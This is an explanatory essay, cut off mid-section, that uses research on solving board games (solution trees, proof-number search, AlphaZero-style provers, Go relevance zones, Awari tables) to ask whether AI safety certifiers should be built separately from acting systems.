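# Should AI systems that act and systems that certify safety be built differently?

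## Playing a game, solving it and certifying a system

Certifying an AI system means issuing a verdict that the system, or one of its actions, is safe in some exact sense. Most AI systems are instead built to carry out tasks, such as steering a vehicle or winning a game, and people judge them by their results. A safety verdict has to meet a different standard, because it covers cases that nobody has tried yet, and one bad case makes it wrong.

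For decades, programmers have written programs that play board games well and programs that solve them, which means proving who wins when neither side makes a mistake. The best methods for playing and for solving differ in several ways, and some people infer from this that a separate process, aimed at proof, should certify the safety of AI. The research covers only games, where the rules fit on a page and everyone agrees on what counts as winning.

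The *actor* is the system that chooses and carries out actions, and the *certifier* is whatever process issues the safety verdict. Most of the vocabulary for discussing whether people should build the two differently comes from games.

### Policies and values

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. *Strongly Solving 2048 4×3* (Kaneko and Yamashita, 2025) follows the usual definition in machine learning, in which a policy assigns a probability to each available action in each state. A policy that always puts all the probability on one action amounts to a map from positions to moves, which game theorists call a strategy. Even a program that picks legal moves at random has a policy, because the definition doesn't require the moves to be good.

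Quality enters with the game-theoretic value, the result of a game when both sides play perfectly. Take a two-player game with no dice and no hidden cards, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every game ends. Count a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, from the viewpoint of the player to move. The rules give each finished game its value. Every other position p gets its value from the positions one move ahead:

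V(p) = the maximum, over all legal moves m, of −V(p after m)

The minus sign reflects the change of turn. A position is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. Working backwards from finished games gives every position a value, including the opening one. It follows, as Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913, that if neither player has a forced win, each can make sure of not losing.

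Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, turns the same idea into a test of strategies. A strategy is optimal exactly when, in every position, its move preserves the position's value. Proving differs from playing because a proof must cover every position. Garrido Merchán had a language model write out the weights of small game-playing networks and then tested ten of them. For six, the test covered every reachable position, as many as 104,399 in one game, and so settled whether the network was correct. For two games on standard-size boards, a complete check was infeasible, so the evidence is statistical.

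In machine learning, "value" also has a looser meaning. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, explains that a program can store exact values in a table when a game has few positions, but must approximate them when it has many, typically with a neural network that has far fewer weights than the game has positions. The network's output is an estimate, which can be very good on average but wrong for the current position.

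When a game involves chance, even a complete solution may guarantee only an average score. Kaneko and Yamashita computed the best possible policy for a 12-cell version of the puzzle game 2048, in which a new tile appears at random after each move. Their solution covers all 1.15 trillion reachable states. From the most common starting positions, the policy's expected score is about 50,724 points, but some games will score well below that.

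### Three grades of solved game

Solving a game means establishing its game-theoretic value, usually with a strategy that achieves that value against every reply. Solutions differ in how much they contain, and researchers still use the three grades set out in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence* (Allis, 1994).

An ultra-weak solution establishes only the value of the starting position. The standard example is Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. Hex cannot end in a draw, and an extra stone never hurts its owner. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, pretend to be the second player and follow that strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the first player must have a winning strategy. This proves that a winning strategy exists but doesn't show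 which moves to make. Allis pointed out that a program with only an ultra-weak solution may be unable to play the game at all.

A weak solution adds a strategy for each player that secures at least the game-theoretic value from the starting position, whatever the opponent does. A strong solution gives the best play from every legal position. Allis required the strategy in both cases to run on "reasonable resources", by which he meant something like a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without this requirement, chess would count as solved, because searching the whole game tree is a perfect strategy, even though nobody can carry it out. Researchers who call a game solved without further comment normally mean weakly solved. Allis adopted that convention, and the survey talk *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (2023) also follows it.

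Despite its name, a weak solution fully guarantees the result, but it need not exploit an opponent's mistakes. Tic-tac-toe is a draw under perfect play, so a player with a weak solution may draw every game, even when the opponent blunders into a lost position. If one side can force a win, a weak solution need not give the other side any skill. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2026) proposes a grade between weak and strong, which covers the positions that can arise when one player follows a fixed optimal policy and the opponent plays anything. In Connect Four, with an existing strong solution as a guide, this set of positions was 9,074 times smaller than the full set the rules allow.

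By analogy, most safety claims look like weak solutions. Under such a claim, a system that starts from a given point will avoid disaster whatever its surroundings do, though it may not take the best action at every moment. The claim does not apply if the system starts from a situation that the proof did not cover.

### One good move, or an answer to every reply

For a game that one side can win, a weak solution is a *solution tree*, a strategy written out in full, with one move for the winner and every legal reply for the loser. *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) describes it as a tree of OR-nodes, where the winner moves and needs only one winning move, and AND-nodes, where the loser moves and every reply must lose.

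Suppose a game lasts exactly six turns, each player has ten legal moves at every turn, and the player who moves first can force a win. To win one game, the first player needs to find three good moves. A solution tree must also cover every reply the opponent could make. It starts with one opening move, to which the opponent has 10 replies, and the first player needs an answer to each. The opponent can respond to each answer in 10 ways, which makes 100 positions where the first player needs a third move. The opponent then has 10 options for the last turn, so the tree ends in 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 final positions, and the first player must have won in all of them. The tree contains 1 + 10 + 100 = 111 decisions for the first player, compared with three in a single game.

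The solution tree is still much smaller than the full game tree, which has a million final positions. With b moves per turn and d turns, a solution tree has about b^(d/2) final positions and the full tree has b^d. But even the solution tree becomes too large in long games. At 40 turns it has 10^20 final positions, while the player needs only 20 good moves. Proving a draw takes roughly twice as many final positions, because each side must show that it can avoid losing. In the six-turn game, the two solution trees share only the line where both strategies meet, so the proof covers 1,999 final positions. Takizawa calculates that the semi-strong grade increases the search by at most a factor proportional to d, provided that the program always examines the best move first.

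Most of the 1,000 lines contain moves that no sensible opponent would make. A player can ignore these moves unless they happen, but a prover has to account for all of them. Wu and colleagues explain that this causes problems for a program that learned from its own strong play, because foolish moves lead to positions unlike any in its training, and accuracy tends to drop the further a position is from the training examples. They cite earlier work in which adding two meaningless stones to a Go board made AlphaZero-like networks misjudge the position.

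The standards can differ greatly in how hard they are to meet. Suppose a program has a 99% chance of picking a winning move in each of the 111 positions, and its errors are independent. It then has about a 97% chance of getting all three decisions in one game right, but only about a 33% chance of getting all 111 right. Independence is a generous assumption, because real errors tend to cluster in lines of play that did not come up in training.

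A prover must cover every possible reply, but can sometimes cover many with a single argument. The Hex argument covers all of them in a few sentences. *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving* (Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses "relevance zones" in variants of Go. A relevance zone is a region of the board such that no move outside it can change the result, so one line of play answers every reply outside the zone.

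### How AlphaZero learns

Much recent work on solving games starts from AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind built to play them. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program learns a game from its rules alone. A neural network takes in a position and produces a policy, which is a probability for each move, and a value, which is an estimate of the expected result between −1 and +1. Before each move, the program runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, a series of simulated continuations from the current position. Each simulation favours moves that the search has seldom tried, that the policy gives a high probability and that have led to good values so far. The search keeps running averages of the values from the simulations. It ends with new move probabilities, based on how often it visited each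 move, and these are usually better than the network's original ones. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself in this way. Training then adjusts the network to bring its value closer to the actual result of each game (by minimising the squared error) and its policy closer to the probabilities from the search. The improved network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

AlphaZero learned chess starting from random play, then played a 100-game match against the champion program Stockfish, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72. It examined about 80 thousand positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish, but its neural network had learned which moves it could skip.

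That selectivity helps a player. Plaat recalls that game programmers grew up with minimax search, which tries all moves in case a harmless-looking one leads to a deep attack, and that Monte Carlo tree search upset them by "deliberately missing moves" and playing better Go. A proof, however, must cover every reply the loser could make. The value estimate is also poorly matched to proving, because it predicts the result of games between copies of the current program rather than the result under perfect play. Wu and colleagues note that it doesn't favor the quickest of several winning moves either, which doesn't hurt a player but may force a prover to search a far larger tree.

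### From a solved game to a certified system

Someone who distrusts the program that found a solution tree can still check the tree. A short program walks through it and confirms that it gives a legal move at each of the winner's turns, that it includes every legal reply at each of the loser's turns, and that every line ends in a win. An object that can be checked this way is called a *certificate*. The small program that accepts or rejects it is the *checker*, and the program that searches for it is the *prover*. The prover can be very unreliable, as long as a sound checker examines everything it produces.

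Takizawa makes a related distinction between a "solution artifact", the stored values and moves that a program looks up while playing, and a "proof certificate", the extra information that lets a third party verify the artifact. The artifact can support perfect play without the work showing that other moves were no better, but the certificate must include that work or a way of redoing it.

A certifier is *sound* if it never certifies anything false and *complete* if it can certify everything true. It can easily be sound by rejecting every request, or complete by approving every request. Soundness matters most for safety, because a false approval lets a dangerous system through, while a false refusal only reduces usefulness. But people will soon stop using a certifier that refuses nearly everything. In a finite game, a certifier can in principle be both sound and complete, because every true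 win has a solution tree, although the tree may be too big to find. This isn't possible for computer programs in general. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no procedure can always reach a correct verdict about any non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs compute. Practical certifiers give up some completeness and return "unknown" or "no" for some systems that are safe.

A certificate also requires a specification and a world model. The *specification* states exactly what counts as safe, and the *world model* describes the environment in which that claim is proved. Games supply both, since the specification is "White wins from here" and the world model is the rulebook. For a warehouse robot that must never strike a person, somebody has to write down what counts as a strike, how fast people may move, how well the brakes grip and how far off the sensors can be. The proof then applies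 to the warehouse as described, and the real one may differ. The parts that must be correct for a certificate to be reliable are called the *trusted base*. They include the specification, the world model and the checker, but need not include the prover.

The methods used to solve games can be applied to safety by treating the environment as the opponent. Everything the actor does not control takes the loser's place in the solution tree, and the legal replies become whatever the world model allows to happen. This step is natural, but it is the one the analogy depends on most, because a warehouse, unlike a game, does not come with a list of legal moves.

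### The argument for a separate certifier

With these terms the argument under test runs as follows.

1. Proving that a result holds against every reply is a different task from achieving it in play.
2. Different methods, meaning different kinds of search and different training targets, suit the two tasks.
3. Strong performance gives no guarantee of correct behaviour in every case.
4. Some claims about the safety of AI systems need such a guarantee.
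5. So certification of those claims should be a separate process, aimed at proof.

The evidence for the difference in task (1) is good, and the counting example already provides most of it. Among researchers who work on both playing and solving games, Lin and colleagues call solving a "similar, yet different task", and Wu and colleagues call it harder. The tasks are still similar enough that strong players make useful guides for provers. The champion checkers program Chinook, for example, helped in the proof that checkers is a draw.

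The evidence for the claim about methods (2) is more mixed. Researchers have successfully used networks that estimate the size of a proof instead of who will win, so the training target does seem to matter. But Wu and colleagues report that none of the main search algorithms dominates the others for solving games. Those algorithms include alpha-beta search and Monte Carlo tree search, which are both common in game-playing programs, and proof-number search, which Allis developed in his work on solving games. Their own solver uses Monte Carlo tree search.

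Strong play does not guarantee correct play (3). In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained an AlphaZero-style program on Connect Four and compared its moves with those of a perfect solver. The two agreed on 78.5% of moves, and none of the 60 games was free of error. The solver's scores reward faster wins, so some disagreements may be moves that only delayed a win, but in a sample game the program also moved between won, drawn and lost positions. This was a small academic system, but the far stronger Go program KataGo makes mistakes too.

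The need for guarantees (4) depends on what the system is for and on who or what might exploit a flaw, so no experiment on games can establish it. Suppose the winner's strategy fails in just one of the 1,000 lines. A tester who plays 100 games with random replies will miss the flaw about nine times in ten. If the eventual opponents also move at random, the strategy will fail in one game in a thousand, and a measured rate like that is enough for many purposes. But an opponent who searches for the flaw, and who may try again after each defeat, can find it and then win every game. The case for proof is therefore strongest where something searches for weaknesses or where a single failure is intolerable. In an environment with real randomness, a proof may offer no more than a bound on the probability of harm.

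The last step is weaker than it appears. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on who finds it, so the four premises don't rule out an actor that writes its own certificates and submits them to a checker. How much separation the conclusion requires depends on what "separate" means.

### Four meanings of "built differently"

The claim that actors and certifiers should be built differently may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

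They may mean a different training target. Wu and colleagues' Proof Cost Network keeps AlphaZero's training process, including self-play, and changes only what the value output predicts, which is now proof size. This is the mildest form of separation and the one that game experiments test most directly.

Using a different system is a bigger change, because the certifier has its own program or weights and shares no parts with the actor. In practice the two are not always fully separate. In checkers, for example, Chinook was used alongside a dedicated solver. Separate systems also do not automatically make independent errors, since two networks that share no weights can still have learned from the same data and have the same blind spots.

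An acting system and a proving system can use the same network and still differ in their trusted base, the parts that have to be correct. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for mathematics, is built much like a game player. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it adapts AlphaZero's design to proving: a policy network ranks the possible next steps of a proof, a value network estimates how hard the rest will be, and a tree search explores the options. But nobody has to trust the networks or the search, because the proof language Lean checks the finished proof.

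Finally, an organisation other than the developer could issue the verdict. The worry here is about incentives, since a company in a hurry to release a product might settle for an easy specification. Research on games does not address this problem, and an outside body does not necessarily use a different method. For example, a regulator that ran the developer's own learned safety judge would have exactly the same trusted base as the developer.

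## Search and training that aim at a proof

If proving and playing call for different methods, a program built to prove should finish a proof sooner than a similar program built to win. Game researchers have tested this by designing searches that look for the proof that takes the least work instead of the best move, and by training networks to predict how hard a position will be to prove.

### Counting what is left to prove

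Kishimoto, Winands and colleagues (2012), in *Game-Tree Search Using Proof Numbers*, contrast a tournament program, which needs a move that is "probably best", with a solver, which needs one that is "provably best". Proof-number search, the method they survey, does not estimate who is likely to win. It keeps two counts for every position in its tree. The *proof number* is the smallest number of unexamined positions that must turn out to be wins to prove a win. The *disproof number* is the matching count for proving there is no win.

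| Position | Proof number | Disproof number |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet examined | 1 | 1 |
| Finished, and won | 0 | infinite |
| Finished, and not won | infinite | 0 |
| Winner to move | minimum over the moves | sum over the moves |
| Loser to move | sum over the replies | minimum over the replies |

The last two rows follow from the shape of a solution tree. The tree includes only one move at each of the winner's turns, so only the move that takes the least work to prove counts. It must also include an answer to every reply by the opponent, so the work for all the replies is added together.

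Suppose the winner can start with move P or move Q. The opponent has three replies to P and two replies to Q, and the program has examined none of the resulting positions. P then has a proof number of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 and Q has 1 + 1 = 2. The starting position takes the smaller number, 2, so the search follows Q and examines the opponent's first reply. The winner has four moves there. Proving that any one of them wins would be enough, so the position's proof number stays at 1, but a disproof would have to show that all four fail, so its disproof number rises to 4.

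Q still has the smaller proof number, so the search returns to it. At the loser's turns, the search follows the reply with the smallest disproof number, because that reply is the most likely to expose a failure quickly. That is now the second reply. Suppose every move the winner has there loses at once. That position's proof number becomes infinite, and so does Q's, because Q's proof number is a sum that includes it. P's proof number of 3 is now the smallest, so the search moves to P.

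The program needs no knowledge of the game beyond its rules. It tends to follow lines in which the opponent has few replies, and it can follow them very far. Kishimoto and colleagues report that solvers of this type have found checkmates in shogi (Japanese chess) that take more than a thousand moves. Alpha-beta search, the traditional method of chess programs, has trouble with narrow, deep proofs because it examines most lines to a similar depth.

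The basic method also uses a lot of memory, and it can search so deeply that it returns needlessly long solutions. A depth-first version, df-pn, reduces the bookkeeping. It stays in one part of the tree until the counts there pass a threshold that depends on the next-best alternative, then goes back up to compare the alternatives again.

*Monte Carlo Game Solver* (2020) lists Go-Moku, Fanorona and small-board versions of Lines of Action, Breakthrough and Hex among the games that researchers have solved with some form of proof-number search. Although this search aims at a proof, it resembles the Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaZero. Kishimoto and colleagues note that both methods repeatedly select a position at the edge of the tree, expand it, evaluate the new positions and pass the results back up. The results differ in kind, since proof-number search passes up counts of remaining work while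 Monte Carlo tree search passes up average results.

### How a playing program helped to solve checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, far too many to examine one by one. In 2007, Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the development of the champion program Chinook, and his colleagues announced a proof that the game is a draw.

The team worked backwards from finished games to compute the exact result of every position with ten or fewer pieces, and stored the results in endgame databases. A managing program grew a proof tree from the opening towards these databases. It sent difficult positions to other computers, which Wu and colleagues explain combined Chinook with a depth-first proof-number solver. When these computers proved a win, loss or draw, the manager treated the position as finished. Otherwise, they returned an estimate that the position was a likely win or loss, and the manager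 used it to decide where to expand the tree next.

Chinook's estimates therefore influenced the order of the work but never counted as results, so a misjudged position would have slowed the proof without making it wrong. A false entry in the databases, however, could have made the proof wrong.

Schaeffer and colleagues produced the best-known proof in the field by combining a game-playing program with a prover, rather than starting again with a program that had only the rules.

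### Leaving out moves that cannot matter

A prover can skip an opponent's move only if the move is guaranteed not to change the result. Moves outside a region called a relevance zone have that guarantee, and most recent work on solving Go positions depends on these zones.

The test problems come from "life and death", the part of Go about whether a group of stones can escape capture. In a variant called Killall-Go, the whole game is one such problem. On a 7×7 board, Black begins with two stones and must kill every white stone to win, while White wins by making any group safe.

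Shih, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Novel Approach to Solving Goal-Achieving Problems for Board Games*, build the zones backwards from the end of each line. A line ends when a white group becomes unconditionally alive, meaning Black could not capture it even with unlimited moves in a row. The zone is then the group and the area it encloses. One step back, where White made the winning move, the zone also includes the point White played. Where Black is to move, the zone is the union of the zones from the replies that the program examined. In Go the program sometimes has to enlarge a zone, because whether a move captures stones or is banned as suicide can depend on stones just outside it.

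In one example, Black plays at the edge of the board and White's answer makes a group unconditionally alive. Black's stone lies outside the resulting zone, so the same answer would have worked against every other black move outside it, and the program doesn't need to search those moves. The zone contains only three empty points, and Black cannot legally play on one of them. Once the program has found White's answers to the other two, it has proved the position after examining three black moves.

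Earlier programs looked for zones by letting the attacker pass and seeing what the defender needed to survive. Passing is usually a terrible move, so this effort was often wasted. Shih and colleagues' program tries strong moves first, then works out which of them were irrelevant. This lets the researchers add zones to an AlphaZero-style search without changing the order in which it considers moves.

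### Training for a quick win

Because AlphaZero's training doesn't reward faster wins, Shih and colleagues introduced a training method, Faster to Life. Their network predicts the chance of winning within d moves, for every d from 1 to 30. If White makes a group safe on the 21st move, the game counts as a win for d = 21 and above and a loss for smaller d. During self-play the program adjusts the deadline to keep White's chances near 50%, so the network practises on deadlines that are hard but possible to meet.

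They tested the new target and the zones separately and together. The table shows how many problems each combination solved.

| Problems | Neither | Zones only | New target only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 on a 7×7 board | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| 106 on a 19×19 board | 0 | 36 | 6 | 68 |

The small-board result is the better evidence for the target, because Shih and colleagues trained both networks for the same game and gave every version the same limit of 500,000 simulations per problem. With zones in place, changing the target raised the number of problems solved from 5 to all 20, although 20 problems is a small sample.

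On the large board, the two networks differed in more than their target. The comparison network came from ELF OpenGo, which was trained to play full games. The Faster to Life network was trained on life-and-death problems, and its input also marked the stones it had to save. Some of the gain from 36 to 68 problems solved, out of 106, may therefore come from training on the same kind of problem as the test. An older solver, which used proof-number search and hand-written Go knowledge, solved 11, and someone first had to mark the part of the board it should search.

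The new target had little effect without the zones. This may be because a faster win shortens each line but leaves the opponent just as many replies at every turn, and those replies make a proof large.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined the large-board solutions in detail. By then the solver also had a table of proved patterns. Once it has proved that White lives with a certain arrangement of stones inside a zone, the result holds for every position with the same arrangement there, whatever the rest of the board looks like. The table raised the number of problems solved in five minutes from 68 to 83 and made the solver 4.74 times faster across those 83.

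One problem shows how stored patterns can shorten a search. The network gave a clumsy but workable move a probability of 0.24 and the better move 0.13, so the solver began with the clumsy one. Without the pattern table, it ran about 300,000 simulations on that move and examined 373,086 positions in all. With the table, it finished after 12,566 positions, because patterns it had proved while exploring the clumsy move also applied after the better one.

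The network can be badly wrong about unusual positions. One classic problem requires White to sacrifice three stones in a corner and capture in return later. After White's correct first move, the network's estimate was 0.99 for Black, an almost certain win, although Black loses with best play. As the search went deeper, the estimate fell to −0.95, and the solver completed the proof. Shih and colleagues suspect that such patterns were too rare in the training data. The error only slowed the prover, but a player that relied on the first estimate would have rejected the only sensible move.

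In another problem, the solver with the pattern table proved that a move works even though the source, a well-known problem book by the Go master Cho Chikun, lists it as a failure. The move gives up two stones and lives in a smaller area, and a human player would want the larger territory. The proof is still correct because the solver's goal was only to live. In a third problem, the solver found a second correct answer where the book gives only one.

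### Predicting the size of the proof

The number of moves to a win is only a rough guide to how much work it takes to prove the win. A ten-move win in which the opponent has thirty replies at every turn can be harder to prove than a twenty-move win in which almost every reply is forced. In *AlphaZero-based Proof Cost Network to Aid Game Solving*, Wu, Shih and colleagues (2022) trained one version of their network to find the shortest win and another to estimate the proof cost, the amount of work needed to solve a position.

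The cost version predicts the logarithm of the number of positions that a solver would have to examine. A logarithm is suitable because this number varies widely. In a later set of Killall-Go openings, the proofs with a fixed network ranged from 38 million positions to more than 10 billion. The network learns from self-play in which the two sides compete over the length of the proof instead of the result. The side trying to win chooses moves with a low predicted number of positions, and its opponent chooses moves with a high one to delay defeat for as long as possible.

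Wu, Shih and colleagues tested the network on problems from 15×15 Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, and 9×9 Killall-Go. It solved more problems than ordinary AlphaZero networks, and Lin and colleagues add that it needed significantly fewer positions to complete its proofs. The experiments used two kinds of solver, one based on Monte Carlo tree search and the other on proof-number search. Because the training process was unchanged and the advantage doesn't seem to depend on a particular search, the experiment is good evidence for the value of a different target.

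The same target has been useful in mathematics. *Learning proofs for the classification of nilpotent semigroups* (2021) concerns an algebra problem that a program can tackle by repeatedly splitting it into cases. One network estimates the logarithm of the number of cases below a given point. Another estimates this for each possible split, and the program picks the split with the smallest value. If the estimates were exact, the resulting proof would be as small as possible. Proofs by cases have the structure of a solution tree, because the prover needs only one good split but must then deal with every case it produces.

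### Training while the proof runs

A network trained for proof cost still learns mostly from sensible play, so its estimates are also less reliable after foolish moves. Wu and colleagues therefore keep training the network during the proof.

The system has a manager and several workers, much like the checkers system. The manager holds the top of the tree and uses the network to estimate how much work it would take to prove each position it reaches. If the estimate is low enough, it sends the position to a worker, which tries to prove it within a fixed limit. Otherwise, the manager breaks the position down further. Meanwhile, a separate trainer keeps a list of up to 1,000 unsolved positions that the manager has recently reached. It generates self-play games from these positions and produces an updated network about every two minutes.

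Wu and colleagues compared this system with one whose network stayed fixed, on 16 Killall-Go openings that they chose with advice from experts, including a professional player of the highest rank. They left out openings that neither version could solve within a day. Both versions ran on nine graphics processors. The fixed version took 11.8 days to solve the full set. The retrained version took 2.8 days and examined 21.69% as many positions.

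Retraining helped most on the hard openings, cutting the time for one of them from 39 hours to about 6. Three of the easiest openings took slightly longer with retraining, for example 1,715 seconds instead of 1,557. On short problems the network has little time to improve, and the trainer occupies a processor that could otherwise be used for proving.

One position from the 39-hour opening shows how retraining saved work. The original network gave one white move a probability of 0.416 and another 0.133. The fixed version examined nearly 1.5 billion positions on the first move. The retrained version also started there, but after an update the second move appeared to need less search, and the retrained version finished the whole position after examining 136 million.

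The choice of training positions makes a large difference. When Wu and colleagues trained on positions the system had already solved, instead of those it was still working on, the total time fell only to 52.67% of the time without retraining. The manager and workers also need to use the same network. In one opening, updating only the workers made the proof take almost three times as long as it did with no retraining.

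As the network adapts to one part of the tree, it forgets what it learned about others. Wu and colleagues think this is acceptable and probably even desirable, because the manager's tree already stores everything the system has proved. This is one of the clearer cases in which training that suits a prover would be bad for an actor, which may have to deal with any familiar situation again and so needs to retain what it learned.

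### Weighing the chance of success against the cost

A losing move can have a very small estimated proof, so a prover that chooses moves only by estimated proof size can waste effort searching for a proof that doesn't exist. *Expected Work Search* (Randall, Müller and colleagues, 2024) therefore combines estimated proof size with the estimated chance of winning, which is the quantity that game-playing programs use.

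Let X be a position, and let C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on be the positions after each legal move, in the order in which the program will try them. WR(C) is the estimated probability that C is a win for the player to move there, who is the opponent of the player at X. Each position has two expected costs, one in case it is lost and one in case it is won:

EWloss(X) = EWwin(C₀) + EWwin(C₁) + EWwin(C₂) + …

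EWwin(X) = EWloss(C₀) + WR(C₀) × EWloss(C₁) + WR(C₀) × WR(C₁) × EWloss(C₂) + …

If X is lost, the program must show that every move fails, so it adds up the work for all the moves, as proof-number search does. If X is won, the program can stop at the first move that works. It has to search the second move only if the first fails, which happens with probability WR(C₀), and the third only if the first two both fail.

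Suppose a player has two promising moves. Move A leaves the opponent a 5% chance of winning and would take 10,000 positions to prove. Move B leaves the opponent a 20% chance and would take 200. Someone who only wants to win the game picks A, because it wins 95% of the time instead of 80%. For a prover, the expected costs are:

A first: 10,000 + 0.05 × 200 = 10,010 positions

B first: 200 + 0.20 × 10,000 = 2,200 positions

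The prover should start with B. B is four times as likely to fail as A, but finding out whether it fails takes little effort, and the prover can still try A afterwards.

With more than two moves, the program doesn't need to compare every possible order. Swapping two neighbouring moves affects only their own two terms in the sum. If their costs are a and b, trying A first is worse exactly when a + WR(A) × b is greater than b + WR(B) × a, which rearranges to

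a / (1 − WR(A)) > b / (1 − WR(B))

So the program divides the number of positions it would have to search for each move by that move's chance of success, and tries the move with the smallest result first. Here A scores 10,000 / 0.95, or about 10,526, and B scores 200 / 0.80, or 250. B would remain the better start until it required searching more than about 8,400 positions.

Proof-number search would also choose B, because it always takes the smallest count. That is the right choice if the first move tried is sure to work, but not if B is nearly hopeless. If B leaves the opponent a 99% chance of winning, starting with B requires searching an expected 200 + 0.99 × 10,000 = 10,100 positions, slightly more than the 10,010 for starting with A. The difference is small at a single position, but choices like this occur throughout the tree.

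The formulas simplify by treating the chances of different moves as independent and by assuming that an attempt takes the same amount of work whether it succeeds or fails. Randall and colleagues defend them by pointing to the program's performance. They obtain the estimates with very little computation, by playing random moves to the end of the game. The results give the win rate, and the number of legal moves along the way gives a first estimate of the work.

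To measure how much each ingredient contributes, they removed one at a time and ran the programs on 600 positions from 6×6 Go, with a limit of five minutes per position. They also tested a solver based on alpha-beta search.

| Program | Average time | Positions over five minutes | Positions solved faster than by the full program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 2.32 s | none | – |
| Without win rate | 19.70 s | 11 | 16.0% |
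| Without proof size | 19.58 s | 14 | 28.5% |
| Alpha-beta solver | 22.63 s | 11 | 5.2% |

Removing the player's estimate hurt the program as much as removing the prover's. The version without proof size, which is close to an ordinary Monte Carlo tree search, beat the full program on more than a quarter of the positions, but its failures were often severe.

The comparison favours the full program, because Randall and colleagues took from each game the earliest position that this program could solve within ten seconds. This excluded positions that a rival could solve quickly but the full program could not. Their results on empty boards don't have this problem. The full program solved 5×5 Go, played under a common rule against repeated positions, in a little over five hours, while none of the other three finished within a day. It solved 5×5 Hex in a quarter of a second, compared with 4 seconds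 for an alpha-beta program, 30 seconds for a Monte Carlo program, and 758 seconds for a program using depth-first proof-number search.

### Proving the same thing again

A player that has found a winning move gains nothing by looking for another, but a prover may gain from looking for another proof, because some proofs are easier to reuse than others. Lin and colleagues re-solve positions that their solver has already proved, aiming to make the relevance zones smaller. With a smaller zone, more of the opponent's moves are irrelevant, and the zone's pattern is more likely to turn up in other positions.

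After the first proof, the program forbids the solver to use any point outside the zone it has found, and also one point inside it. If the solver still finds a proof within 20,000 simulations, the program repeats the process with the new, smaller zone. If not, it tries forbidding a different point. It stops after five failures in a row, on average after about eight rounds. The best of three ways to choose the forbidden point was to pick the one that the fewest parts of the existing proof depended on.

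On 10,000 positions from 7×7 Killall-Go, the average zone shrank by about 14%, from 26.49 points to 22.77. Zones that covered more than 40 of the board's 49 points lost nearly 8 points on average, while those of 20 points or fewer lost about one. In the most extreme example, the original proof had White making groups safe in different corners depending on what Black did, so the combined zone covered the whole board. The new proof kept all the fighting in one corner.

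The Proof Cost Network could not have found this improvement by itself, because in some positions both moves led quickly to a safe group and the network's estimates for them hardly differed. Lin and colleagues measured the size of the zones but not how much time smaller zones save in later proofs, so it is still unclear whether they save more time than the extra work takes. They expect so, because the program can store the patterns permanently and use them on larger boards.

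### How different a prover has to be

The claim that proving favours different methods is better supported for training targets than for search. The Proof Cost Network outperformed AlphaZero's networks under two kinds of search, and Faster to Life quadrupled the number of small-board problems solved. No search algorithm has a comparable record. Proof-number search solved several games before other methods did, but it came last on 5×5 Hex, where it took about 25 times as long as Monte Carlo tree search. Proof numbers can also help a program play games. Randall and colleagues describe PN-MCTS, which adds proof numbers to Monte Carlo tree search and has done better than the plain version in a number of games.

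Most of the learned provers are modified game-playing programs that keep AlphaZero's type of network, its self-play and usually its search. Playing skill still helps them, as it did in the checkers proof, because a prover that can't distinguish good moves from bad ones will spend much of its time trying to prove false claims.

These methods affect how long a proof takes, not whether it is correct. Shih and colleagues' solver proved 36 of the large-board problems with a network trained only to play Go, and those proofs are as valid as the others. Speed still matters a great deal in practice, because a prover with a fixed budget fails on problems that take too long.

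None of these experiments involved a safety claim, so applying their results to AI safety requires an inference. If the pattern carries over, people who build a certifier should train its prover to find proofs that take little computation, a different target from the actor's, and give it access to what the actor has learned. The actor's estimates of which actions work would help the prover decide what to try first, as Chinook's estimates did in checkers.

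Knowledge of the subject may matter more than the search or the target. Given little more than the rules of Hex, a program by Randall and colleagues examined almost 94 million positions to solve the 6×6 board. When they added basic facts about the game, such as which pairs of points guarantee a connection and which moves are never better than some other move, the same program solved the board after examining 26 positions.

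## How far the strongest players fall short of perfect play

Nothing checks a player's move before it is made, so a bad guess can lose the game, whereas a prover's bad guess wastes time. The claim that strong performance gives no guarantee therefore depends on whether the best players still make bad guesses. The small Connect Four program that fell short of a perfect solver can't show whether they do. Other researchers have compared much stronger programs with exact solutions, or trained opponents to look for weaknesses in them.

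### Champions checked against exact tables

Awari is an African game in which two players move stones around a board of 12 pits, each trying to capture more than half the stones. In *Awari Is Solved*, Romein and Bal (2002) worked backwards from finished games through 889 billion positions and proved that the game is a draw if both sides play perfectly. They then checked eight games from the 2000 Computer Olympiad between Marvin and Softwari, programs of world-championship standard that people expected to play almost perfectly. Marvin chose a correct move 82% of the time and Softwari 87%. Some mistakes came as early as the third move, while the programs were still following their prepared openings.

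Romein and Bal counted a move as wrong if it let the player capture fewer stones than possible, even if the winner stayed the same. The programs lost about a quarter of a stone per move on average, and Romein and Bal estimate that the programs would lose to the perfect database about 27 stones to 21. The games stopped once 34 stones were left because both programs had exact tables for the rest, so the percentages leave out the part they would have played perfectly.

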